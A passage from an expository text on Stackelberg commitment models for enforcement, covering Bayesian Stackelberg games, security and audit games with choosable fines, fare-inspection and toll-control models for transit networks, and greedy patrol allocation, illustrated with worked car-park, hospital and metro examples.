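The constraint ensures that a follower who hears "play *j*" does best by obeying. In the example above, the solution is to recommend R every time and play U and D with probability 0.5 each.

With one follower, the leader gains nothing by varying her recommendations. Suppose she recommends L on some days and R on others. Her payoff is an average of her payoffs on the two kinds of day. Her strategy on each kind of day makes the recommended action a best response, so she could use either strategy every day. The better of the two gives her at least the average payoff. With two or more followers this argument fails, and varying the recommendations can help.

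The single program also shows why commitment is valuable. If we add constraints that give the leader an incentive to follow her own part of the plan, the solutions are the game's *correlated equilibria*, in which both sides follow recommendations voluntarily. Adding constraints cannot improve the optimum, so a leader who commits does at least as well as in any of these equilibria.

### A population as one follower of unknown type

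A regulator faces many people with different gains, which looks like a different problem from a game against one follower. The two are the same if payoffs add up across people. Let *N*_θ be the number of drivers of type *θ*, *N* the total number of drivers, and *U*_θ(*x*) what the regulator gets from one driver of type *θ* who responds optimally to policy *x*. The regulator's total is

the sum over *θ* of *N*_θ*U*_θ(*x*) = *N* × the sum over *θ* of (*N*_θ/*N*)*U*_θ(*x*).

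The last sum is the regulator's average payoff against a single driver who is of type *θ* with probability *N*_θ/*N*. Multiplying by *N* doesn't change which policy is best. Facing 100 drivers at car park A, 80 at B and 70 at C is therefore equivalent to facing one driver who parks at A with probability 0.4, at B with probability 0.32 and at C with probability 0.28.

This approach assumes that no driver's decision depends on what other drivers do, and that the regulator's objective is a sum over drivers. The second assumption fails if, for example, violations do no harm until 50 cars have filled the spaces reserved for permit holders, because the average harm from one driver then doesn't determine the total. Similarly, the method in *Generalized Principal-Agency* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2024) covers a sender who tries to persuade many receivers only if the sender's payoff is a sum over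 receivers.

Game theorists call the best commitment against a follower of unknown type a *Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium*. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) gives the usual definition, in which the leader knows the probability of each type but only the follower knows his own type.

The leader can still use linear programs, but she needs one for every combination of responses. With *K* types and *M* actions there are *Mᴷ* combinations, as *Responding to Promises* (2024) notes. For the three car parks, one of the eight combinations is that drivers comply at A and violate at B and C. The program for it is

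maximise 100 + 80*b* + 70*c*,
subject to *a* ≥ 0.6, *b* ≤ 0.5, *c* ≤ 0.5 and *a* + *b* + *c* ≤ 1.

Ten types with five actions each would require almost ten million such programs.

Often many combinations of violating and complying types are impossible. If all types use the same car park, the inspector chooses only one probability, *s*, and the types stop violating one after another as *s* rises. Ten types then allow only 11 combinations instead of 1,024. A problem with many types is therefore hard only if the regulator can also deter many different groups of types without deterring the rest.

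### How hard unknown types are

Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the best commitment against a follower of unknown type is NP-hard. A population is equivalent to one such follower, so the problem is also NP-hard for populations whose members can have any payoffs. The result does not settle whether the problem is still hard when the population has a simpler structure, such as drivers who each stay at one site.

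Approximating the best commitment is also hard. Gan and colleagues report that, for any constant *ε* above zero, guaranteeing the leader 1/*K*^(1−*ε*) of the best possible payoff is NP-hard, where *K* is the number of types. With 100 types and *ε* = 0.1, this share is about 1.6 per cent.

A simple strategy that considers only one type comes close to this limit on what fast methods can guarantee in the worst case. Suppose the leader's payoffs are never negative, which Letchford and colleagues also require so that shares of the optimum make sense. The leader solves the problem for each type separately, multiplies each resulting payoff by that type's probability, and uses the strategy for the type with the highest product. The best overall payoff cannot exceed the sum of these *K* products, so the highest product is at least 1/*K* of it.

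The difficulty disappears if the leader can treat types differently and randomise over recommendations. In the version that Gan and colleagues solve in polynomial time, the follower first reports his type. The leader then draws a strategy and a recommended action at random, from a plan that makes it best for the follower to report truthfully and follow the recommendation. The plan multiplies two unknowns, the probability *π* of making a recommendation and the strategy *x* that goes with it, so Gan and colleagues replace *πx* with a single variable *z*, solve the resulting convex problem, and recover *x* as *z*/*π*. If the leader can only assign one fixed mixed strategy to each reported type, the problem is as hard to approximate as before. A tax authority could conceivably offer such a scheme, since taxpayers already report on themselves, but a parking patrol has no chance to ask drivers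 their type.

### Methods from security games

Airport security made the problem with unknown types practically important. Praveen Paruchuri and colleagues wrote it as a mixed-integer linear program, with a yes-or-no variable for each action of each type. If *v* is the highest payoff that a type can get and *q* is 1 when that type plays action *j*, the main constraint is

0 ≤ *v* − (the type's average payoff from *j*) ≤ *M*(1 − *q*).

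When *q* is 1, *j* must be a best response, and when *q* is 0, the big *M* removes the upper limit. Ten types with five actions each need only 50 yes-or-no variables. Letchford and colleagues note that this method is much faster than first listing every combination of responses. It became the basis of ARMOR, which placed random checkpoints on the roads into Los Angeles International Airport and chose routes for the airport's dog patrols.

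Security games also have too many leader actions for a linear program to give each one its own probability. A defender with ten identical patrols and 100 targets can assign them in about 17 trillion ways. The usual solution is to use only 100 variables, one for the probability that each target has a patrol. The defender then has to turn these probabilities into daily assignments.

Suppose one inspector should spend half the days at A and half at B, and another should spend half at B and half at C. If they draw lots separately, both go to B on a quarter of days. They can avoid this by tossing one coin for both of them. On heads, the first goes to A and the second to B, and on tails, the first goes to B and the second to C. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem guarantees that a schedule without overlaps exists whenever the probabilities add up to at most 1 for each inspector and for each site.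 In 2010, Korzhyk and colleagues used this theorem to solve a class of security games in polynomial time.

Faster methods can lose this guarantee. ORIGAMI, which builds up the set of targets most attractive to the attacker, can handle a million targets, but its probabilities may be impossible to carry out if patrols have to follow fixed schedules.

### A fine the regulator can choose

All of these methods take the fine as given. Suppose the regulator at car park A can choose both the inspection probability *s* and the fine *k*. With an inspector who prevents violations, a driver who gains 30 complies if

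30*s* + *sk* ≥ 30.

The term *sk* multiplies two unknowns, so the constraint is no longer linear. This matters most when the regulator wants drivers to remain willing to violate, for example to earn revenue. A driver is indifferent at an inspection rate of 0.6 with a fine of 20, and at about 0.23 with a fine of 100. Halfway between these policies, the rate is about 0.42 and the fine is 60. The driver complies there because the rate is above the threshold for that fine, 0.33. The set of policies under which drivers are willing to violate is therefore not convex, so standard methods for convex problems don't apply.

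The policies under which the driver complies form a convex set, because averaging any two of them gives another such policy. A single constraint of this kind is manageable, but difficulties arise when the follower compares several options and the same fine applies to all of them.

### The audit game

*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) studies a hospital that audits its staff's access to patients' records. An employee wants to look at one record without permission, and the hospital can audit one record. The hospital commits to a probability *pᵢ* of auditing each record *i* and to a fine *x*, which the employee pays only if the hospital audits the record he looked at.

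The fine costs the hospital *ax*, whether or not anyone pays it. For Blocki and colleagues, this cost represents the productivity lost when staff work in fear of punishment. It differs from Becker's cost of imposing a fine, which is zero when nobody breaks the rule.

Let *Gᵢ* be the employee's gain from record *i* if there is no audit, and *Lᵢ* the part of it that an audit takes away, apart from the fine. His average payoff is *Gᵢ* − *pᵢ*(*Lᵢ* + *x*). As in Conitzer and Sandholm's method, the hospital solves a separate problem for each record *t* that the employee might choose:

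maximise *pₜB* − *ax*,
subject to *Gᵢ* − *pᵢ*(*Lᵢ* + *x*) ≤ *Gₜ* − *pₜ*(*Lₜ* + *x*) for every other record *i*,
with audit probabilities that add up to 1 and a fine between zero and some maximum.

*B* is how much better off the hospital is if it audits record *t* than if an outsider, such as a journalist, discovers the violation. The constraint now contains *pᵢx* and *pₜx* on opposite sides and is not convex.

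Consider a hospital with three records and a maximum fine of 10.

| Record | Gain without an audit | Gain with an audit, before the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrity | 10 | 2 |
| Current patient | 4 | 4 |
| Former patient | 3.7 | 3.7 |

The hospital loses 50 from an unaudited violation of the celebrity's record, 10 from an unaudited violation of any other record, and nothing from an audited violation. Even with a fine of 10, it cannot make every violation unprofitable. It does best to protect the celebrity's record and make the current patient's record the most attractive one to violate, while auditing the current patient's record as often as it can.

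### Why searching for the best fine fails

Once the hospital fixes the fine *x*, the constraints contain only unknown probabilities multiplied by known numbers, so the problem is a linear program. With a fine of 1, for example, the employee's payoff is 10 − 9 × (audit probability) for the celebrity and 4 − (audit probability) for the current patient. The solutions show why solving this program for a few fines and then searching near the best one can miss the optimal fine.

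| Fine | Audits of celebrity | Audits of current patient | Audits of former patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| 3 | 61% | 24% | 14% |
| 10 | 48% | 27% | 24% |

As the fine rises to 1, the celebrity's record needs fewer audits, and the hospital can use the saved audits on the current patient's record. Above 1, the fine makes the current patient's record so risky that the employee would switch to the former patient's, so the hospital has to audit that one too. At high fines, the audits saved on the celebrity's record again outweigh this extra auditing. If the fine costs the hospital very little, its payoff therefore peaks at fines of 1 and 10. A search that compares fines of 3 and 10 and then discards everything below 3 misses the best fine, which is 1.

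A closely spaced grid of values avoids this problem but can take too long. If neighbouring values are *ε*′ apart, the cost term alone can cause an error of *aε*′. A number with *K* binary digits can be as large as about 2*ᴷ*, so with 30 digits *a* could be a billion, and keeping the error below 0.01 would take about a hundred billion linear programs.

### How the constraints split

Blocki and colleagues get around this by showing that at the optimum, for each record other than *t*, either the hospital never audits it or its constraint is *tight*, meaning that the employee is indifferent between it and record *t*. This is because audits beyond what a record needs are wasted, and the hospital could use them on record *t* instead. The algorithm separately checks the two exceptions, a fine of zero and a policy of always auditing record *t*.

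The hospital audits only the records that would, if unaudited, give the employee more than his payoff from record *t*, and it audits each just often enough to bring his payoff down to that level. If the hospital sorts the records by their unaudited gain, those that need audits are therefore all at the top of the list. With *n* records, this leaves at most *n* possible groups to audit instead of 2^(*n*−1).

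For each position of the line, the tight constraints give every other audit probability in terms of *pₜ* and *x*. Since the probabilities add up to 1, *pₜ* then depends only on *x*. In the example, suppose only the celebrity and the current patient need audits. Indifference between them means that

10 − (1 − *p*)(8 + *x*) = 4 − *px*,

where *p* is the audit probability for the current patient, and so *p* = (2 + *x*)/(8 + 2*x*). If *a* is 0.5, the hospital maximises

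10(2 + *x*)/(8 + 2*x*) − 0.5*x*.

The derivative is zero when (8 + 2*x*)² = 80, which gives a fine of 2√5 − 4, or about 0.47. The algorithm also checks the ends of each range, here fines of 0 and 1, and then the case where all three records need audits, but none of these does better than a fine of 0.47.

The best fine in this example is irrational, so a computer can only approximate it. With more records, the derivative leads to a polynomial of higher degree, whose roots the algorithm finds numerically. Blocki and colleagues prove that it gets within *ε* of the best payoff for record *t* in time proportional to at most

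*n*⁵*K* + *n*⁴log(1/*ε*),

where *K* is the number of binary digits in each input. The hospital runs it once for each record. Every further decimal place of accuracy adds a fixed amount of work, whereas with a grid it multiplies the work by ten. An algorithm with a guarantee like this is a *fully polynomial-time approximation scheme*. If the solution is a rational number, a slower version finds it exactly.

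The basic model assumes that the employee always looks at some record. Blocki and colleagues also let him do nothing, by adding a dummy record with no gain and no penalty. If the hospital can and wants to deter every violation, it then chooses the lowest fine that deters them all, like the fine of about 46 at the three car parks.

This method requires that the hospital face a single employee whose gains it knows. With several types of employee, the hospital would again have to consider every combination of their choices, and each combination would have its own set of products. A problem with a non-convex constraint can therefore be easier to solve than one with linear constraints and many types.

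### Several inspectors

Hospitals usually have more than one auditor, and a manager may be allowed to audit only her own staff. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2014), in *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources*, extend the model to this case. The program now needs a variable for each pair of auditor and record. They start with the simple grid of fines, arguing that the inputs don't need many digits because nobody knows the payoffs to many decimal places.

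Blocki and colleagues then remove the variables for individual auditors. For any group of auditors, the audit probabilities of the records that only they can audit cannot add up to more than the number of auditors in the group. If one manager is the only person who can audit 40 records, those 40 probabilities add up to at most 1. Blocki and colleagues prove that any probabilities that satisfy these limits, with none above 1, correspond to a schedule the auditors can carry out.

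The drawback is that there can be many groups. In their worst-case example, 20 auditors with overlapping responsibilities lead to more than 92,000 constraints. There are far fewer constraints when each manager audits only her direct reports, or when the records fall into a few classes, such as celebrities and everyone else. In such cases, the approximation scheme for one auditor also works for several.

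The change also saves time in practice. With 200 targets and 100 auditors, the grid method took 81 minutes instead of 234. For a security game with 5,000 targets, 1,000 patrols and no fine to choose, the new version took about two hours. Blocki and colleagues estimated from a 12-hour run that the original version would have taken 76 days. Their test cases put the auditors into groups with no targets in common, which suits the method particularly well.

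The paper also lets the fine differ from record to record, with a separate cost for each. The best fine for record *t* is then always zero, since a fine there costs money and pushes the employee toward other records. If the hospital also fixes *pₜ*, each constraint requires *pᵢ*(*Lᵢ* + *xᵢ*) to be at least a known number. This constraint is convex, like the one for car park A, where drivers comply. Efficient solvers exist for such problems, so the hospital needs a grid only for *pₜ*.

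### When the problem becomes linear again

A program can stay linear despite a product of two unknowns if they matter only through that product, because a single variable can replace it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, consider a leader who promises to pay the follower for certain outcomes. A payment is like a fine in reverse, and it is also multiplied by a probability. Both sides care only about the average payment, so this average can replace the product as the variable. The leader again needs one linear program per follower action. With several types of follower, the problem is NP-hard, as it is without payments.

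The same substitution works for fines if each site can have its own fine and imposing fines is free. Let *f* = *sk* be the expected fine at car park A. The compliance condition becomes 30*s* + *f* ≥ 30 and a maximum fine of *K* becomes *f* ≤ *Ks*, both of which are linear. Averaging *s* and *f* across the two earlier policies gives an inspection rate of about 0.42 and a fine *k* of about 42, and the driver is still indifferent.

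In the hospital example, separate fines would allow a penalty of 10 for reading the celebrity's record and none for the current patient's. The hospital could then audit the celebrity's record a third of the time and the current patient's two thirds. This catches far more violations than the 30 per cent possible with a common fine, but the hospital would have to tell staff that they can read an ordinary patient's record without a penalty. Most hospitals would want the same rule for everybody. With a common fine, *f*/*s* must be equal at every site, which makes the problem nonlinear again. A cost of *ax* also makes it nonlinear, because the cost depends on the size of the fine and not on how often anybody pays it.

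A regulator that wants full compliance can set a common fine at the legal maximum if punishment costs it nothing. Each product of the fine and an inspection probability is then a known number times a probability, so the regulator can find the plan that needs the fewest inspections with one linear program.

This shortcut does not always work for a regulator that cannot stop all violations and wants to influence which ones occur. Even if fines cost the hospital nothing, its best common fine is 1, because a fine of 10 would force it to spend a quarter of its audits on the former patient. The maximum fine is better only if the law allows a fine of just over 14, enough to make every violation unprofitable.

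## Fare inspection from 2012: evaders who choose their route

On public transport, the law usually fixes the fine, and the operator decides where and when to inspect. *TRUSTS* (Yin, Jiang and colleagues, 2012) modelled this decision for the Los Angeles Metro, which had no gates or turnstiles. About 300,000 people rode it each day, and a 2007 report estimated that 6 per cent of riders had no ticket and that the annual loss was $5.6 million.

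### Riders who keep to their route

In this model, each rider makes the same trip at the same time every day and chooses only whether to pay. A ticket costs $1.50 and the fine is $100. A rider evades if the chance of inspection is below 1.5 per cent, which is the gain from evading divided by the fine, as with a parking patrol that only writes tickets.

The leader is the sheriff's department, which wants as much revenue as possible from tickets and fines together. Each rider pays the fare or the expected fine, whichever is smaller. Revenue from a rider therefore rises with the inspection rate until it equals the $1.50 fare, and then stays there. At the three car parks, revenue dropped to zero at the threshold because the regulator counted fines but not permit sales.

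Without that drop, the problem is almost a linear program. Let *N*_θ be the number of riders of type *θ*, *r*_θ what each of them pays on average, *T* the fare and *k* the fine. For each section *e* of the line at a given time, *xₑ* is the expected number of patrols there and *fₑ* the share of passengers that one patrol can check. The program is

maximise the sum over *θ* of *N*_θ*r*_θ,
subject to *r*_θ ≤ *T*,
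*r*_θ ≤ *k* × (the sum of *fₑxₑ* over the sections of the trip),
and limits on the number and length of patrols.

The department wants every *r*_θ to be large, so each equals the smaller of its two limits, and the program needs no yes-or-no variable to record who evades. Ties don't matter, because an indifferent rider pays $1.50 on average either way. The Blue Line alone has 46,630 types of rider, far too many for the general method of solving one linear program for each combination of responses.

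To avoid listing the trillions of possible patrols, the program also treats them as a flow through a network whose points are stations at particular times, and requires as many patrols to leave each point as arrive there. A simple procedure then splits the flow into individual patrols. In the first version, some of these patrols were too long because the program limited only their average length. Yin and colleagues fixed this by copying the network for each starting time and removing all points beyond the end of the shift. They also added a small penalty for switching trains or moving between train and platform. Without it, the best four-hour patrols made 19 to 27 switches on average. Giving up 3 per cent of revenue reduced this to fewer than ten.

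The program still slightly overestimates revenue, because it can count a rider's chance of inspection on a single day as more than 100 per cent. In simulations with one four-hour patrol, actual revenue was at least 96.5 per cent of the program's figure on every line. It ranged from $1.22 per rider on the Red Line to $1.48 on the Green Line. With a seven-hour patrol, 6.8 per cent of Red Line riders still had an expected fine below $1.30 and so clearly preferred to evade. But almost half had an expected fine between $1.30 and $1.70, so a small error in how riders judge the risk could greatly change the evasion rate.

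In a first trial in January 2012, officers carried out two of the computed patrols, checked 851 riders and cited 41 (about 5 per cent) for evasion. The trial had no other patrols for comparison, so it can't show whether the schedule deterred anyone. The model treats all inspectors alike, whereas *Visible or Covert?* (2026) compares uniformed and plain-clothes inspectors.

*A Stackelberg game to optimize the distribution of controls in transportation networks* (Borndörfer, Omont and colleagues, 2012) applies a similar model to the toll that Germany has charged heavy trucks on its motorways since 2005. Drivers again keep to fixed routes. Maximising revenue is a linear program, but minimising the number of evaders is not, because it needs a yes-or-no variable for each route to capture the abrupt change in the count when that route reaches its threshold.

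The two objectives led to different results around Berlin, where about 1,620 trucks pass per hour. With 55 checks an hour, the plan that maximised revenue left 54 per cent of drivers better off evading, and the plan that minimised evasion left 31 per cent. If inspectors followed the traffic, 97 per cent were better off evading, although revenue was never more than about 4 per cent below the maximum.

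### When evaders can take another route

Route choice can make an inspection plan much less effective. At the three car parks, inspection probabilities of 0.6 at A and 0.4 at B prevent 132 units of harm if indifferent drivers comply. Suppose drivers at A can park at C instead, where the longer walk counts as a loss of 5. Nobody inspects C, so all 100 of them park there without a permit and gain 25 each. The same plan then prevents only 32 units. To deter these drivers, the regulator would have to inspect all three car parks often enough at the same time.

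Correa, Harks and colleagues (2017), in *Fare Evasion in Transit Networks*, study this problem for public transport. A rider either buys a ticket and takes the fastest route, or evades and takes any route. The operator inspects each section *e* with probability *sₑ*, and these probabilities add up to at most a fixed budget. For an evader whose route has *n* sections and a travel cost of *c*, with time converted into money, the expected cost is

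*c* + *k*[1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)…(1 − *sₙ*)].

The evader's chance of meeting no inspector is the product of the chances of avoiding inspection on each section of the route. With a 50 per cent chance of inspection on each of two sections, the evader escapes a quarter of the time. The evader pays at most one fine, because the fine includes a ticket for the rest of the trip.

This formula describes a *nonadaptive* rider, who keeps to the planned route even after getting caught. But a rider who has just paid the fine no longer has a reason to avoid inspectors, so an *adaptive* rider switches to the fastest remaining route.

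Suppose the fine is 2 and the trip begins with a section that takes no time and has an inspector half the time. The rider then chooses between a fast section, which has no travel cost but always has an inspector, and a slow section, which has a travel cost of 1 and no inspector. A nonadaptive evader has an expected total cost of 2 on either route. An adaptive evader plans to take the slow section but switches to the fast one if caught, so the total cost is 2 half the time and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.5.

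The nonadaptive cost is 4/3 of the adaptive one here, and Correa and colleagues prove that the ratio is never higher. Let *D* be the extra travel cost of the adaptive rider's planned route compared with the fastest, and *x* the chance of getting caught on it. Leaving aside the cost of the fastest route, a nonadaptive evader pays at most *D* + *xk* on the planned route and at most *k* on the fastest. The adaptive evader pays at least (1 − *x*)*D* + *xk*. The ratio is largest when the two nonadaptive costs are equal, so that *D* = (1 − *x*)*k*, and it is then

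1/(1 − *x* + *x*²).

This reaches its maximum of 4/3 at *x* = 1/2. The proof doesn't require inspections on different sections to be independent.

The best route is easier to compute for adaptive riders, even though their behavior is more complicated. As long as they haven't been caught, the best way to continue from a station doesn't depend on how they got there. An algorithm can therefore start at the destination and work backwards, much like standard shortest-path methods. This method fails for a nonadaptive rider because the risk on a later section matters less if an earlier section was already risky. Correa and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for approximating the best nonadaptive route as closely as desired.

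### Why the operator's problem is hard

The operator's problem is strongly NP-hard even when riders can find their best routes quickly. This holds for both kinds of rider, whether or not the operator can set ticket prices, and even with only two groups of riders and no travel costs.

The proof uses the *multicut* problem, which asks whether closing *q* sections of a one-way network can cut off two groups of riders from their destinations. Suppose each group has one rider, the ticket and the fine both cost 1, and the inspection probabilities can add up to *q*. The operator can collect 2 only if an evader is certain to meet an inspector on every route. The chance of escaping inspection on a route is the product of the chances on its sections, so it is zero only if one of those sections always has an inspector. There are at most *q* such sections, and closing them would cut off both groups.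 A fast way to find the best inspection plan would therefore also solve the multicut problem, which is strongly NP-hard.

If the inspection probabilities on a route added up, two sections with a probability of 0.5 each would also guarantee an inspection. The operator could then spread inspections more freely, and the problem would be a linear program. Without travel costs, riders lose exactly what the operator collects, as in Los Angeles, so the hardness in this proof comes entirely from multiplying the escape probabilities.

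### How close a linear program comes

Correa and colleagues approximate the chance of getting caught by the sum of the probabilities. This sum is never smaller than the true chance, so the value of the resulting linear program is an upper bound on revenue.

If the operator can also set ticket prices, the program's inspection plan earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the maximum revenue from nonadaptive riders. The operator charges each group the most it will pay, which is the cost of its cheapest way to evade minus the travel cost of the fastest route. If the inspection probabilities on a route add up to *σ* ≤ 1, the true chance of getting caught is at least 1 − e^(−*σ*), which is at least 63 per cent of *σ*. For adaptive riders, the 4/3 bound lowers the guarantee to about 47 per cent.

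A one-way ring with three stations shows where the loss comes from. Three riders each travel over a different pair of its three sections, the fine is 1, travel costs nothing, and the inspection probabilities can add up to 1.5. The linear program inspects each section with probability 0.5 and predicts a revenue of 3. But each evader escapes a quarter of the time, so the operator can charge only 0.75 per rider, or 2.25 in total. Inspecting one section all the time and another half the time would bring in 2.5. On longer rings of this kind, the program's plan approaches the 63 per cent limit.

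The program has no such guarantee when ticket prices are fixed. Suppose 100 riders can take either a direct line or one of many side routes, which have no inspectors but take extra time that riders value at 1. The ticket and the fine are both 2. If the operator inspects the direct line 49 per cent of the time, the riders stay on it without a ticket and pay an average of 0.98 each. At 51 per cent the expected fine is 1.02, so they all take side routes and pay nothing. If the operator could lower the ticket price to 1, it would keep them on the direct line.

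Correa and colleagues got much better results than these worst cases when they tested 5,600 instances based on the Dutch railway, the Amsterdam metro and random networks. They started from the linear program's plan and repeatedly moved a little inspection from one section to another, keeping each change that raised revenue. The best plans came within about 5 per cent of the upper bound on average with fixed fares, and within about 2.5 per cent with flexible ones. Privacy rules made the actual travel data unavailable, so the study drew origins, destinations and passenger numbers at random, even for the railway and metro instances.

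On the complete Dutch network with fixed fares, this search took about 15 minutes on average for nonadaptive riders and 21 seconds for adaptive ones.

### Fines that add up

The German toll researchers had used the same approximation from the start, which amounts to assuming that an evader pays a new fine at every inspection. *Network Spot Checking Games* (Borndörfer, Buwaya and colleagues, 2014) lets drivers choose their routes under this assumption. The cost of evading is then a sum over sections, so each driver only has to solve an ordinary shortest-path problem.

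The inspectors' problem remains NP-hard even if each driver has only two routes, because drivers now also bear costs, such as fuel and time, that bring the inspectors no revenue. In the proof, each group of drivers pays only once inspection reaches a certain threshold. Just below it, drivers evade on a route where most of the cost is travel. At the threshold, they switch to a route where the whole cost is toll, and revenue jumps. Choosing which groups to make pay is a knapsack problem.

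A linear program can still find the plan that maximises the drivers' total costs. On the German motorway network, with 50 teams of inspectors, this plan earned at least 99.3 per cent of the maximum revenue from tolls and fines. But Borndörfer and colleagues give an artificial example in which such a plan earns nothing while another earns something. When only tolls counted as revenue, the plan earned as little as 70 per cent of the best known result on one random network.

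Correa and colleagues measured how much revenue is lost by using the additive approximation when evaders pay only one fine. They took inspection plans from the mixed-integer program in *Optimizing Toll Enforcement in Transportation Networks* (2013) and let riders respond to the true probabilities. Their own best plans earned about 5 per cent more on random networks, 7 per cent more on the Amsterdam metro and 2 per cent more on a network of major Dutch stations. On some metro instances the difference exceeded 20 per cent.

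The loss is probably smaller on motorways, where inspections are rare. In the 2012 toll study, the inspection probabilities on a route never added up to more than 0.2. When they add up to exactly 0.2, the true chance of getting caught is at least 0.18.

### Fares that riders will pay honestly

An operator can also take the inspections as given and set only the fares. Bó and Ko (2026), in *Incentive-Compatible Pricing of Public Transportation*, look for the highest fares at which no rider gains by underpaying. Riders in their model can travel without a ticket, buy one for only part of the trip, or combine several cheaper tickets.

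The answer is to charge the expected fine for each section and add these amounts up over the trip. If inspectors pick passengers at random and fine an evader at every inspection, the price of a section is

fine × (inspectors on the section)/(passengers on the section).

Any mixture of tickets and unpaid sections then costs a rider the same as the full ticket, so nobody gains by cheating. If the fare for the trip were higher, riders would do better without a ticket. The operator has to find prices and passenger flows that are consistent with each other, but it doesn't have to solve a hard optimisation problem. More passengers on a section make inspection less likely for each of them, which lowers the section's price and attracts still more passengers. Bó and Ko prove that a consistent set of prices and routes exists, and in their application a simple procedure found one within a few rounds.

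They applied this to the Washington DC Metro, which has gates, and asked what would happen if it switched to random inspection. They combined passenger counts from 2012 with fares from 2019 and assumed 30 inspectors, about the same number per passenger as in Berlin. They had to set the fine between $61 and $222, depending on the time of day, for the new fares to bring in as much as the old ones.

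With the old fares, many riders would underpay. The morning fare from Huntington to L'Enfant Plaza is $3.80, which is less than the expected fine of $4.67 for making the whole trip without a ticket. But a ticket as far as Pentagon costs $3.25, and the expected fine on the busy last section is only $0.22, so a rider who buys that ticket and stays on to L'Enfant Plaza saves 33 cents on average.

| Fares | Revenue lost, inspectors spread evenly | Revenue lost, inspectors follow passengers |
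|---|---|---|
| Old fares unchanged | 62% | 51% |
| Old fares, lowered where riders would underpay | 21% | 15% |

The fully adjusted fares would lose no revenue, but they range from $0.12 for a short, busy trip to more than $18 for some long ones. In the second row of the table, every fare stays at or below its old level, and lowering the fares that riders would otherwise avoid paying is enough on its own to recover most of the lost revenue.

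These figures are based on the assumptions that every rider takes any chance to save money and that the number of trips stays the same. They also leave out income from fines, so an operator that keeps the fines would lose less than 62 per cent by leaving fares unchanged. A bigger obstacle is that the maximum fine in Washington has been $50 since 2019, less than the model requires at any time of day. The highest honest fare is proportional to the fine, so with the same inspectors, evening rush-hour fares would have to fall to less than a quarter of those in the model.

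## Patrols at many sites: when the problem is a linear program

The operator's problem is NP-hard when fare evaders can switch routes. When drivers always use the same car park, the difficulty depends on the regulator's goal. Jalota and colleagues study sites where everybody has the same gain. They prove that, for the same sites, drivers and inspectors, a revenue-seeking regulator can find its best plan by sorting a list, while a regulator that wants to prevent harm has an NP-hard problem.

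In this model, *R* inspectors patrol any number of sites. Site *i* has *Nᵢ* people who each gain *dᵢ* from violating, and together their violations would do harm *Hᵢ* a day if no inspector ever came. An inspector is at site *i* with probability *sᵢ*, and these probabilities add up to at most *R*. An inspector's presence prevents violations, so the deterrence threshold is *tᵢ* = *dᵢ*/(*dᵢ* + *k*), where *k* is the fine.

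### How the lower level drops out

Under the revenue objective, site *i* brings in an average of *kNᵢsᵢ* a day as long as *sᵢ* is at most *tᵢ*. Above that threshold, everyone complies and the site brings in nothing.

Suppose a plan inspects site *i* at a rate above its threshold *tᵢ*. If the regulator cuts the rate to *tᵢ*, people there become indifferent between complying and violating, and under the optimistic rule they violate. The site then earns *kNᵢtᵢ* instead of zero. The cut also frees inspection time and doesn't affect other sites, because people don't move between them. Any plan that exceeds a threshold can therefore be improved, so the regulator only needs to consider plans that keep every site at or below its threshold.

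In the plans that remain, everybody violates everywhere. The regulator no longer has to work out who complies, and the troublesome product of the inspection rate and the share of violators is now just the inspection rate. The whole bilevel program shrinks to

maximise *k* × the sum of *Nᵢsᵢ*,
subject to 0 ≤ *sᵢ* ≤ *tᵢ* for every site, and the sum of *sᵢ* ≤ *R*.

This is a linear program. People's incentives enter it only through the upper limit *tᵢ* on each inspection rate. We need to consider only the case in which everyone violates, whereas the general method would have to try other combinations of responses too.

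The regulator can solve this program without a solver by listing the sites from the busiest to the quietest, inspecting each up to its threshold, and stopping when the inspectors' time runs out. To see why this *greedy* rule is optimal, suppose a plan spends time at a quiet site while a busier one is still below its threshold. Moving a small amount of time *ε* to the busier site raises revenue by *kε* times the difference in the number of people, so the plan was not optimal. Sorting the list is the slowest step, and an ordinary computer can sort a million sites in seconds.

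A revenue-seeking regulator ranks sites only by the number of people at each, because an hour of inspection yields the same fines per violator everywhere. A larger gain from violating only lets the regulator stay longer at a site before people start to comply. If fines differ between sites, the regulator ranks them by *kᵢNᵢ* instead.

For the three car parks, with a fine of 20, the program is

maximise 20 × (100*a* + 80*b* + 70*c*),
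subject to *a* ≤ 0.6, *b* ≤ 0.5, *c* ≤ 0.5 and *a* + *b* + *c* ≤ 1.

The greedy rule gives A its full 0.6 and B the remaining 0.4. Revenue is 20 × (60 + 32) = 1,840 a day, compared with 1,667 when the inspector divides the days evenly. All 250 drivers violate, including the 70 at C, where the inspector never goes. The inspector turns away 92 cars on an average day, which prevents 92 units of harm, but only as a by-product.

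The solution also shows what more inspection time would be worth. Extra time would go first to B, where inspection brings in 20 × 80 = 1,600 per day. B reaches its threshold after another tenth of a day, and further time would then go to C, where it brings in 1,400 per day. Once C also reaches its threshold, more time is worth nothing to this regulator.

### The jump in prevented harm

Under the harm objective, site *i* contributes *Hᵢsᵢ* below the threshold and the full *Hᵢ* from the threshold on. Below it, the inspector prevents violations only by being there. At the threshold, people also comply on the days when nobody is watching. The contribution therefore jumps by

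*Hᵢ*(1 − *tᵢ*) = *Hᵢk*/(*dᵢ* + *k*).

At A this comes to 40 units.

As before, the regulator gains nothing by patrolling a site above its threshold. But it can no longer assume that everybody violates, because its best plans make people comply. It has to choose the sites where it will patrol enough to bring about compliance.

Jalota and colleagues show that there is always a best plan with at most one partly covered site, which is a site inspected at a rate above zero but below its threshold. Suppose a plan partly covers A, B and C at rates of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, preventing 40 + 24 + 21 = 85 units of harm. Below the threshold, an hour of inspection prevents more harm at A than at C, so we move 0.2 from C to A. A then reaches its threshold and contributes 100. We move the remaining 0.1 from C to B, where it prevents more harm. The plan now inspects A at 0.6 and B at 0.4, which prevents 132 units,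 and only B is partly covered. The same procedure works for any number of sites.

The regulator therefore has to choose which sites to cover fully, and it spends any leftover time at the most harmful of the others. At the car parks, the best choice is to cover B and C, which prevents 150 units if indifferent drivers comply but earns no fines.

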